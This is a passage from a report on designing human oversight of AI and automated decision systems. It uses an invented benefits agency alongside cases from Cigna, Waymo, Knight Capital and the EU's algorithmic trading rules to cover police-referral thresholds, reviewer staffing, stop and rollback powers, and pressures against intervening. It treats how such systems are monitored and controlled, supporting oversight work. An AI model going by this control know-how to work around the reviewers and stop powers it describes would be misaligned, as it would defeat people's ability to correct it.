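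If a claimant chooses a contact beforehand, the benefits agency also avoids phoning the next of kin in its records, who might be a violent former partner the claimant has fled. Deciding whether to call a teenager's parents is harder, because the teenager can't choose them and they may be causing the distress. The agency would need trained staff to consider that before calling.

An hour is still a long time for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI presents Trusted Contact as an addition to crisis lines and emergency services, and the chatbot keeps directing people to them during the review.

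### How high the threshold should be

A low threshold means contacting the police on weaker evidence. The main argument for it is that a needless visit usually does limited harm, whereas a killing is irreversible. Another is that each company sees only part of a person's life. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, allegedly also simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Each company might reasonably consider its own evidence too weak, even though all of it together would alarm the police.

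Requiring an imminent threat is also a problem because it tends to exclude people who plan slowly. Someone who will attack in eight months may be dangerous today without meeting that requirement.

Attackers are so rare that even accurate monitoring mostly flags harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom ten are planning an attack. A monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Reviewers then refer seven of the nine attackers and 1% of the harmless users flagged. Police receive 107 referrals, 100 of which are for people who pose no danger. If the reviewers loosen their criteria, they might refer eight attackers and 5% of the harmless users flagged, which would add one attacker and 400 harmless people to the referrals.

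Whether four hundred referrals are acceptable depends mostly on what police do with them. Making four hundred phone calls might be justified to prevent a massacre, but that many armed responses like the one at Kenwood would terrify many innocent people, and an officer could easily shoot one of them. The police would also fail to stop some of the attackers they heard about. A company should therefore choose its threshold with the police forces that will receive the reports, and agree with them on milder responses to weaker evidence.

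Referrals also raise a privacy objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a referral passes what they said to a government that can search their home. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI cites the distress of a police visit as a reason to avoid over-enforcement.

People may also stop asking a chatbot for help if they expect it to bring the police. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts, for example, might not mention them. The chatbot then couldn't encourage him to see a doctor, and the monitor would have nothing to detect. This effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

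Finally, a low threshold can cause alarm fatigue. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, a committee of state lawmakers found that frequent notifications had "diluted" the seriousness of the school's lockdown warning, as Good Morning America reported. Police who receive hundreds of weak referrals may also start to take them less seriously.

OpenAI seems right to have dropped the strict test, because people who plan violence rarely describe the whole plan to a chatbot. It is much less clear how much further the threshold should fall, and referral counts alone can't settle that. Companies would also need to publish how many referrals led police to a real danger and how many led them to someone who had been joking or writing fiction.

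Reviewers can also take steps short of calling the police, such as asking a behavioural expert for advice or looking at the case again a week later. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat or pausing an account is easier to reverse than a police visit, but it can also cut off a conversation that was calming the person down.

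### Questions for a written referral rule

An organisation should write its rule for contacting police, family or emergency services before the first emergency, because staff with minutes to decide can't also work out who has the authority. The answers below are for the invented benefits agency. Other deployers will need different ones, and local law may limit what they can disclose.

| Question | The invented agency's answer |
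|---|---|
| What evidence is enough? | A stated intention to kill or seriously injure, with some sign that it is real, such as a weapon, a place or a date. Staff don't need all of these. |
| Who decides, including at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? | The duty senior reviewer, after asking a trained colleague for a second opinion. If the colleague doesn't answer within five minutes, the senior reviewer decides alone. |
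| How quickly? | A person opens the alert within ten minutes, not the hour allowed for other urgent alerts, and decides within 20 more. |
| Whom do staff call? | An ambulance or crisis team for self-harm, and the police for a threat to others. They call relatives only if the claimant has named them as contacts. |
| Does the person hear about it first? | Usually yes for self-harm. For threats to others, not if a warning could increase the danger. |
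| What do staff disclose? | The exact words with the messages around them, any replies from the AI system, the fact that software raised the alert, and what staff have not been able to check. They leave out the rest of the benefits file. |
| What if reviewers disagree? | Either can take the case to the duty manager, who records both views and the reason for the decision. |
| How do staff cancel a report? | They phone the dispatcher, ask for confirmation that officers know, and notify everyone else who received the alert. |
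| What happens to cases that staff don't refer? | A different reviewer looks again after a week, when new messages arrive, and whenever the agency loosens its criteria. |
| What does the agency publish? | The number of referrals every six months, how many involved a real danger, and any known harm from mistaken ones. |

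## Staffing and training the oversight team

The invented agency's referral rule requires a reviewer to open an alert about a threat to life within ten minutes, even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Meeting that deadline depends on how many people the agency employs, when they work and what training they have. Managers can work out most of the staffing numbers before they hire anyone.

### How many reviewers the alerts require

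The basic calculation is:

**reviewers needed = alerts a day × hours per review ÷ usable hours per reviewer**

The agency had planned on half an hour per review. Suppose it times its staff and finds they settle an alert in 12 minutes on average, because the whole record and the reason for the alert are on one screen.

Reviewers spend only part of their paid hours on reviews. In an eight-hour day, breaks, meetings, training and handovers leave a reviewer about six hours at her desk. She spends perhaps 80% of that time, or about 4.8 hours, reviewing, and the rest looking up rules, asking colleagues or recovering from a hard case.

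| Invented example | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 1,170 | 348 |
| Hours of review a day | 234 | 69.6 |
| Reviewers needed | 49 | 15 |
| Reviewers needed if a review takes half an hour | 122 | 37 |

The time per review matters as much as the number of alerts, so the agency should measure it on real cases, including difficult ones.

The audit sample requires another 21 people, because auditors decide each of the 200 daily cases from scratch, which still takes half an hour. At setting B, the agency needs more people for auditing than for answering alerts.

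These figures include only people who are at work. If staff are away on 15% of working days because of holidays and illness, the agency has to employ 18 reviewers to have 15 present.

### Reviews in name only

An organisation can make its staff appear able to handle any workload by assuming shorter reviews. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months in 2022.

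The system behind these denials, PXDX, works from a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Software flags claims that don't match the list. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

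Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, argued that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. That is a reasonable argument for an automatic rule if the list is right, but a doctor's signature on the letter suggests that somebody has judged the individual case.

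Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let two of their three claims go ahead, one for breach of Cigna's duty to its members and one under the state's unfair-competition law, according to the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The judge dismissed the third, which Cigna describes as the main one. In the same report, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. By August 2026 the case was down to two named plaintiffs and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so nobody has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate.

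ProPublica reports that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

An oversight team is too small to read every case if the number of cases multiplied by the shortest time in which a person could read one exceeds the hours the team works. At 12 minutes each, 300,000 cases would take 60,000 hours, or about 175 full-time reviewers working for two months.

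Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets undermine oversight when they reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. The benefits agency should therefore use its 12-minute average to plan how many people to hire, but never to set targets for individual reviewers.

### Why averages fail for urgent alerts

At setting B, 60 of the day's alerts are urgent, and they take 12 hours of work in total. Suppose they arrive over ten hours, and two reviewers sit at an urgent desk the whole time. Some alerts may still have to wait, even though the reviewers have 20 hours between them, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If three come within five minutes, the person whose alert came third may have to wait for a reviewer, even if no more alerts come for the next half hour.

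Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the resulting waits. It starts from the load, *a*, which is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Here *a* is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, meaning that 1.2 reviewers are busy on average. For a desk with *c* reviewers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Work out *W* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *c*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *c*. With two reviewers, this is (1.44 ÷ 2) × 2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.8.
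2. Work out *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! and so on, stopping after *c* terms. With two reviewers, this is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2.
3. The chance that an alert has to wait is *W* ÷ (*S* + *W*), or 1.8 ÷ 4 = 45%.
4. The mean wait is that chance × the time per review ÷ (*c* − *a*), or 0.45 × 12 ÷ 0.8 = 6.75 minutes.

| Reviewers at the urgent desk | Alerts that have to wait | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over ten minutes |
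|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
| 2 | 45% | 7 minutes | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 1 minute | 3% |
| 4 | 4% | 10 seconds | 0.4% |

Two reviewers would meet the one-hour limit for ordinary urgent alerts more than 99% of the time. They would often miss the ten-minute limit for threats to life, unless the software moved those alerts to the front of the queue and a reviewer could interrupt other work to handle them. With three reviewers, about 97% of all urgent alerts would reach a reviewer within ten minutes.

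Staffing three seats for ten hours a day takes 30 desk-hours, or five people at six desk-hours each. The formula already accounts for quiet spells, so they don't need to be subtracted again. The other 288 alerts take 57.6 hours, which is work for 12 people. The total is 17 people, two more than the estimate from the simple average, and the agency would have to employ 20 to allow for absence.

Each reviewer at such a desk is busy only 40% of the time, and a manager looking for savings will notice, but the spare capacity is needed when someone is ill. If one of the three reviewers goes home, the mean wait rises to seven minutes. The same absence on a desk of two would leave one reviewer, who can finish only five of the six alerts that arrive each hour.

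The agency could staff this more cheaply if every reviewer were qualified to handle urgent cases. With nine people working, one of them finishes a case about every 80 seconds and can take the next urgent alert, so the agency wouldn't need a separate desk for urgent cases. But it would have to train everyone to the standard of its senior reviewers. It's probably more realistic to train a few extra people who can join the urgent desk when it is busy.

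Night cover is expensive because staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, not counting cover for breaks. A week has 168 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week and is absent 15% of the time covers 34 of them. The agency's desk already covers 50 hours from Monday to Friday, so it needs three or four more people for nights and weekends. Having someone on call at home would cost less, but that person would have only ten minutes to wake up, log in and read a threat.

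### When all the alerts arrive at once

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is often untrue in an emergency. Waymo runs driverless taxis whose software can ask remote staff for advice. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which slowed answers and added to the congestion.

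SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for police and firefighters. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

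No company can afford to keep enough staff on standby for a day like that, so it also has to reduce the number of requests. Waymo paused its service in the area and later updated its cars to account for power cuts and send fewer requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer vehicles on the road if necessary, according to a letter from its general counsel to US Senator Edward Markey (Nalevanko, 2026).

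The benefits agency could do something similar. If urgent alerts doubled to 12 an hour, the mean wait with three reviewers would rise from one minute to 13. A fourth reviewer, borrowed from the routine queue, would bring it down to about two. If that wasn't enough, the agency could delay all new payment stops until the reviewers had caught up.

### Who does what

Reviewers can't do all the work of oversight. The agency needs at least five roles:

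| Role | Work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line reviewer | Opens alerts, and corrects each decision or records why it should stand | Working hours, with senior reviewers at the urgent desk |
| Subject expert | Answers hard questions, such as whether a 16-year-old can claim without a parent | On call in working hours |
| Engineer | Repairs the AI system, its data feeds and the monitors | On call at all hours |
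| Duty manager | Leads the shift, moves people between queues and takes disputed cases | Whenever the urgent desk is open, and by phone at night |
| Pattern analyst | Compares alerts, audits and complaints to find repeated mistakes | Working hours |

The analyst's job is the easiest to leave out because no single alert requires it. If a wrong rent table affects 140 people and their cases go to 12 reviewers, each reviewer sees about a dozen small underpayments over several days and may correct them without telling anyone.

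The engineer needs permission to change the system. If only the supplier can change it, the agency needs a named engineer at the supplier who answers calls at night. The duty manager must also be able to restrict or stop the system.

In a small organisation, one person can fill several roles, but only if she has time for all of them. When the queue is long, she will probably neglect the pattern work first.

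### Subject experts or trained AI overseers

An agency can recruit reviewers who know benefits law or reviewers trained in how AI systems fail. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes both as common choices. An experienced caseworker can tell whether a claimant had good cause for missing an interview, but may not suspect that the system has counted one payslip twice, because no human colleague would make that mistake. A specialist in AI failures would look for double counting, but couldn't judge the claimant's reason for missing the interview.

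Expertise in the subject doesn't make the work easy. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology, and asked them to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a chance to contribute something of their own, and contact with other overseers.

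The workshops were small and explored people's experiences and needs, so they can't show which kind of reviewer catches more faults. Still, the agency should probably hire caseworkers and teach them about the AI. A caseworker can learn the system's typical mistakes in days or weeks, while learning benefits law takes far longer. The pattern analyst is the exception, since that job depends more on statistics and knowing how models fail.

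### How Waymo staffs its remote assistance

Waymo has published more about its overseers than most companies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives these figures for February 2026:

- About 70 remote-assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time.
- The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each person on duty.
- The vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

If each of the 70 seats takes about five people, the whole team would have about 350 people. The figures also imply an average of less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including quiet spells.

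In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo's head of operations described how the company's remote staff work (McNamara, 2026). Staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and each request goes to the next free person with the right certificate. They may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, but they cannot steer, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A senior group, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. This group can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February nobody had used this tool outside training.

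The letter omits how often the cars request help, and without that number no one can judge whether 70 people are enough. McNamara called it a trade secret. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose it, and no federal standards govern this work.

A quick answer from a trained person can still be wrong. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. Stopping was correct, so the human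 answer introduced the fault, and the car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent it. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using staff abroad who hold no US driving licence, but this answer came from an American office.

### Training, and practice without the AI

New reviewers at the benefits agency first need to learn its system's typical faults, such as counting a document twice. They can then practise on perhaps 50 old alerts with known answers. About half of these should involve real faults, since 43% of live alerts do. A few days beside an experienced reviewer would teach them when to ask for help.

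Waymo's training includes lectures, shadowing and simulations that replay real events. Staff must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and the software blocks any requests they aren't certified to handle. They retrain every six months. The agency could certify reviewers separately for each benefit, and should retrain them whenever the law or the model changes.

Companies respond differently to workers' mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws the worker's certification and requires more training. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora's approach seems better suited to benefits work, where many cases are unclear and reviewers who expect to lose their certification have a reason to hide mistakes.

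Reviewers can also lose skills. Faas and colleagues list this among the known side effects of automation, along with relying too much on the AI. A caseworker who spends two years correcting the system's decisions may find it harder to decide a claim by herself, and a newly hired reviewer may never have learned how.

The audits offer a remedy at little extra cost, since auditors decide claims without seeing the system's answer. The agency has 17 people for alerts and 21 for audits. If all 38 take turns at both, each will spend more than half their time on audits. Nobody should audit a case they have already reviewed, and people new to benefits law will need supervision at first.

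### Shifts and distressing material

Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The nurses whose response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift are further evidence for keeping shifts short. Practice varies a good deal among the companies that answered Markey:

| Company | Typical shift for remote staff | Rules on tiredness |
|---|---|---|
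| Aurora | 12 hours, three or four days a week | Staff can report fatigue and take time off, without retaliation |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Staff can stop if they report fatigue, but drowsiness on duty may lead to dismissal |
| Waymo | Nine hours, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. | Staff can log out, and the software gives their work to others |

Twelve hours looks too long for reading benefits alerts, even with generous breaks. Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour, which gives people time to hand over unfinished cases. Tesla's rule could backfire if workers don't say they're tired because they fear for their jobs.

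Some alerts are distressing to read because they contain suicide notes, threats or descriptions of abuse. Suppose six of the agency's 60 urgent alerts each day are of this kind. Over 250 working days, that makes 1,500, or 300 for each of the five people at the urgent desk. Sharing them among ten people would halve the number each person reads, but the agency would have to train ten people for its most difficult decisions, and each would get less practice at making them.

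Ten trained volunteers would be a sensible compromise. They should be able to leave the rota without giving a reason or losing pay, and to take a break after a bad case without asking. The software can blur images until a reviewer chooses to look, and show the next reviewer a short summary so that she needs to read the whole exchange only if the decision depends on it. Waymo has a programme that assesses its staff for mental overload, though McNamara's letter gives no results from it.

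Reviewers also need help when a decision turns out badly. Suppose a reviewer follows the written rule and does not call the police, and someone dies. Her manager should tell her in person, before she hears it on the news, and arrange for her to see a counsellor during working hours. Someone outside her line of management should then examine the decision.

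## Giving overseers power to stop the system and correct its decisions

Even well-trained reviewers can protect claimants only if the agency lets them change the system's decisions and stop it from making more wrong ones.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if she has:

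- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does, or at least the effects of what it does
- epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which someone who is exhausted may lack
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests involved.

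In the paper's account, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome, so an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer who had no way to act. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In the experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. These results describe feelings, not performance, but a reviewer who thinks her corrections change nothing has little reason to look closely.

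Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument, and deliberately left open how much of each is enough. An organisation therefore has to set its own tests. The invented benefits agency might use these:

| Condition | What the agency checks | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Each month, at an unannounced hour, a reviewer overturns a dummy decision and staff time how long the payment file takes to change | The change arrives after the file has gone to the bank, or never |
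| Epistemic access | Reviewers look at ten old faults and name the action that would have limited the harm | They see that a decision is wrong but don't know how to stop similar ones |
| Self-control | The rota shows hours worked, breaks taken and alerts opened per hour | Someone is in her tenth hour, or gets a new case before she can finish the last |
| Fitting intentions | An anonymous survey asks whether reviewers have ever held back from correcting a decision, and why | The answers mention targets, paperwork or a manager's reaction |

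The dummy test matters because some controls only appear to work. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. They distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. Switching off the entire benefits system would also be real but unattractive. Few duty managers would dare to do it at 3 a.m., so the agency also needs milder controls that people will use.

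### From one decision to the whole system

Suppose the agency installs model 3.3, and the new version misreads payslips from one popular payroll program. About 2,000 of the day's 20,000 cases contain such a payslip. The model gets 220 of these wrong instead of the usual 20, which raises the agency's total from 200 faults a day to 400.

A reviewer can overturn the wrong decisions she sees, but the model will keep making more. The agency therefore needs a range of powers:

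| Power | Who can use it without asking | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn one decision | Any reviewer trained in that benefit | She issues the right decision herself |
| Hold a class of decisions, such as those that rely on this type of payslip | Any senior reviewer | Existing payments continue unchanged, and new claimants with no income get an advance |
| Restrict the system to safer cases | The duty manager | Caseworkers take the excluded cases, starting with the most urgent |
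| Return to an earlier version | The engineer on call, after telling the duty manager | Version 3.2, ready to run and updated with the current benefit rules |
| Switch the system off | The duty manager, or the senior reviewer if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes | Existing payments repeat, people decide the most urgent claims, and the rest wait |

One person should be able to start any of these stops, but ending one should take two people, including someone who had no part in causing the problem. If the senior reviewer mistakenly holds every decision for an hour, she delays about 830 of them by an hour. But if she needed a second person to start a stop, the model would keep making about 17 wrong decisions an hour while she looked for one, and the agency might be unable to undo some of them.

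Going back to version 3.2 is risky because the earlier version may apply out-of-date benefit rules. Engineers should regularly test it on the previous day's cases, since nobody will have time to do this during an emergency.

### When stopping does harm

People depend on the benefits system, so switching it off can also leave them without money for food or rent. The agency has 38 people on duty for alerts and audits. A full stop frees most of their time, because there are no new alerts or decisions to review. If each person works 4.8 hours a day and each case takes half an hour, they could decide about 365 cases a day by hand, less than 2% of the normal number.

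Most of the fallback therefore has to run without human judgement, for example by repeating last week's payment to everyone who received one, because staff can't simply do the same work more slowly. If 300 of the day's new claims come from people with no income, staff can decide those in 150 of their 182 available hours, while the other new claimants wait. This may be tolerable for several days but hardly for a month, because the repeated payments become less accurate as people's circumstances change.

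Overseers can compare the cost of delaying decisions with the harm from letting the system continue. At the earlier average of 500 euros of harm per fault, a day with 400 faults does 200,000 euros of harm before reviewers correct any of them. Stopping all 20,000 decisions would be better only if a day's delay costs the average person less than 10 euros. The case for holding only the affected payslips is much stronger, because 220 faults among those 2,000 decisions do 110,000 euros of harm. Holding them is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 55 euros per person.

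This is why it is useful to know where a fault is. If nobody knows, a broad stop may still be right, and staff can narrow it as they learn more.

A simple off switch is even less adequate in medical care. If an insulin pump's automation fails, the pump should return to a preset background dose, because delivering no insulin could kill the wearer. A hospital that suspends its tool for finding brain bleeds needs enough radiologists on duty to read urgent scans without it.

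### The kill function in securities trading

Trading firms have worked on this problem for longer than most organisations, because a faulty algorithm can lose large sums before anyone responds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets requirements for investment firms that use algorithms to trade. It covers all automated trading, whether or not the algorithm uses AI.

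A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time whenever they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge and a separate risk-control function do this. The risk-control function does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Staff must then respond "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no fixed time limit for this.

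The best-known requirement is the "kill functionality" in Article 12. The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm that wanted to stop one algorithm would have to cancel every order.

Under Article 15, the trading system must automatically disable itself after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also set automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders. It can override these limits only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

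Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have a plan for the remaining orders and positions. They must train staff in these arrangements, write a policy on using the kill function, and test the arrangements every year. In a separate annual test, they must check whether their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months. Firms must also test their out-of-hours contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

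The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so the firm still owns whatever its algorithm has already bought. The benefits agency faces the same limit at 5 p.m. on Thursday, when the payment file goes to the bank. Before then staff can change the file, but afterwards they have to repair the damage person by person.

A benefits agency has little need for five-second alerts, but it could copy the automatic limits, which work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. If the system normally stops about 40 payments an hour, the case-management software could hold any stops beyond 100 in an hour until the duty manager releases them.

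### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading failure in New York four years before the Commission adopted its rules shows what can happen without such controls. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, new orders accidentally activated the old code. A change in 2005 had disabled the code's check for whether a customer's order had been filled, so the server kept trading. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced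 4 million trades.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

| EU rule | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Real-time alerts within five seconds | The main risk screen raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic limits on orders | An account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it stopped nothing |
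| A way to cancel orders and shut down safely | Knight had no procedure for halting the server software and no guidance on when to disconnect it |
| A designated person reviews each important change | Nobody checked the technician's work |

Knight also had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

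Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating at the opening, but the system went on trading while technicians looked for the cause. Assuming that the previous version was safe, the technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code there as well and made things worse. The benefits agency should test version 3.2 before it needs it, and hold the affected decisions before its engineers start looking for the cause.

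A quicker human response would have helped, but not enough. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would still have left the firm with about $740 million of them. The positions would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second, so an automatic stop linked to that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

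Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. The firm had a warning the year before, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Waymo's pause on freeways

In November 2026 Waymo restricted its driverless taxis to safer roads. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including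 Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. It continued to carry passengers on city streets, and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

A partial stop suited this fault because Waymo could identify exactly where the danger was, and most passengers could still reach their destination by a slower route. The supervised tests let engineers work on the problem without exposing road workers to driverless cars.

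The timing of the pause was less impressive, since it began six days after the construction-zone incident and only when the regulator acted. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

It was also the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several cars entered closed sections, and was starting to return by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The fault came back despite corrective steps after the May incidents, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). By late November the company had recalled 4,488 cars because of 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, but it had no final fix yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

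When an organisation stops a system, it should therefore decide then what evidence would justify a restart, before pressure to resume builds. California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The benefits agency could have model 3.3 process 1,000 of the payslips it used to misread, have caseworkers check every result, and then reintroduce the model in one office.

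### Pressures against intervening

Overseers who have the power to intervene may still be reluctant to use it. The most common reason is probably time. Suppose one of the agency's reviewers takes eight minutes to approve a decision and 18 to correct one. In a 4.8-hour day, she could approve 36 decisions or correct 16. If her manager ranks reviewers by the number of cases they close, as Cigna did with its doctors, she will look more than twice as productive if she approves every decision than if she corrects every one. This is another reason not to set targets for individual reviewers.

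Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues raise the possibility that people who must file a report after every override might leave a wrong output alone when they fear they can't explain the change well. They also note that having to justify one's actions can make people more careful. The agency already records a reason for approvals as well as corrections. It should make the two forms equally long and accept "the evidence does not support this decision" as a sufficient reason for a temporary hold.

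Blame is harder to deal with. If a senior reviewer wrongly holds 2,000 decisions, everyone will know the next morning, but if she wrongly does nothing, the harm may emerge months later in scattered appeals that no one connects with her shift. It would help if the agency promised in writing not to punish people for stopping the system in good faith. Managers then have to keep that promise after the first disruptive false alarm, when other staff will be watching. They should also examine serious faults that nobody stopped, and ask who could have acted and what held them back.

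The cost of stopping a system can also make people hesitate. Disconnecting a broker that handles a tenth of the market is expensive, though the SEC does not report that the cost delayed anyone at Knight. The EU trading rules address this conflict of interest by assigning real-time monitoring to both the trader and people outside the trader's chain of command, and by requiring that compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the kill function. At the agency, the person who can switch off the system should not have a bonus that depends on the backlog. The supplier contract should allow the agency to stop at any time without a penalty.

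Role conflicts can arise even without financial pressure. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two duties conflict. A second person should handle the fairness check.

These protections shouldn't exempt corrections from scrutiny. Reviewers can overturn good decisions, and Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed. The agency should include overturned decisions in its random audits.

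### Finding everyone affected

Returning to version 3.2 protects future claimants but does not correct the wrong decisions already made. The agency's CUSUM chart takes 5.4 days on average to detect the change. By then, about 1,080 more people than usual will have received a wrong decision, and each further day of delay adds another 200.

Staff first need to find out when the fault began. The chart gives only a rough date, but the logs show the minute at which version 3.3 made its first decision. The EU trading rules require firms to record what each important software change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. The agency should keep the same records of changes to its prompts, data feeds and benefit rules. If the cause is still unknown, it is safer to start the search several days before the date on the chart.

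The search could then go as follows:

1. The logs list every decision that version 3.3 made from the affected type of payslip. There are 10,800 of these in 5.4 days.
2. Engineers run the same cases through version 3.2, using the inputs as they stood at the time. The versions disagree on 1,500 cases.
3. Reviewers check those 1,500. At 12 minutes each, this takes 300 hours, or less than two days if all 38 people on duty help.
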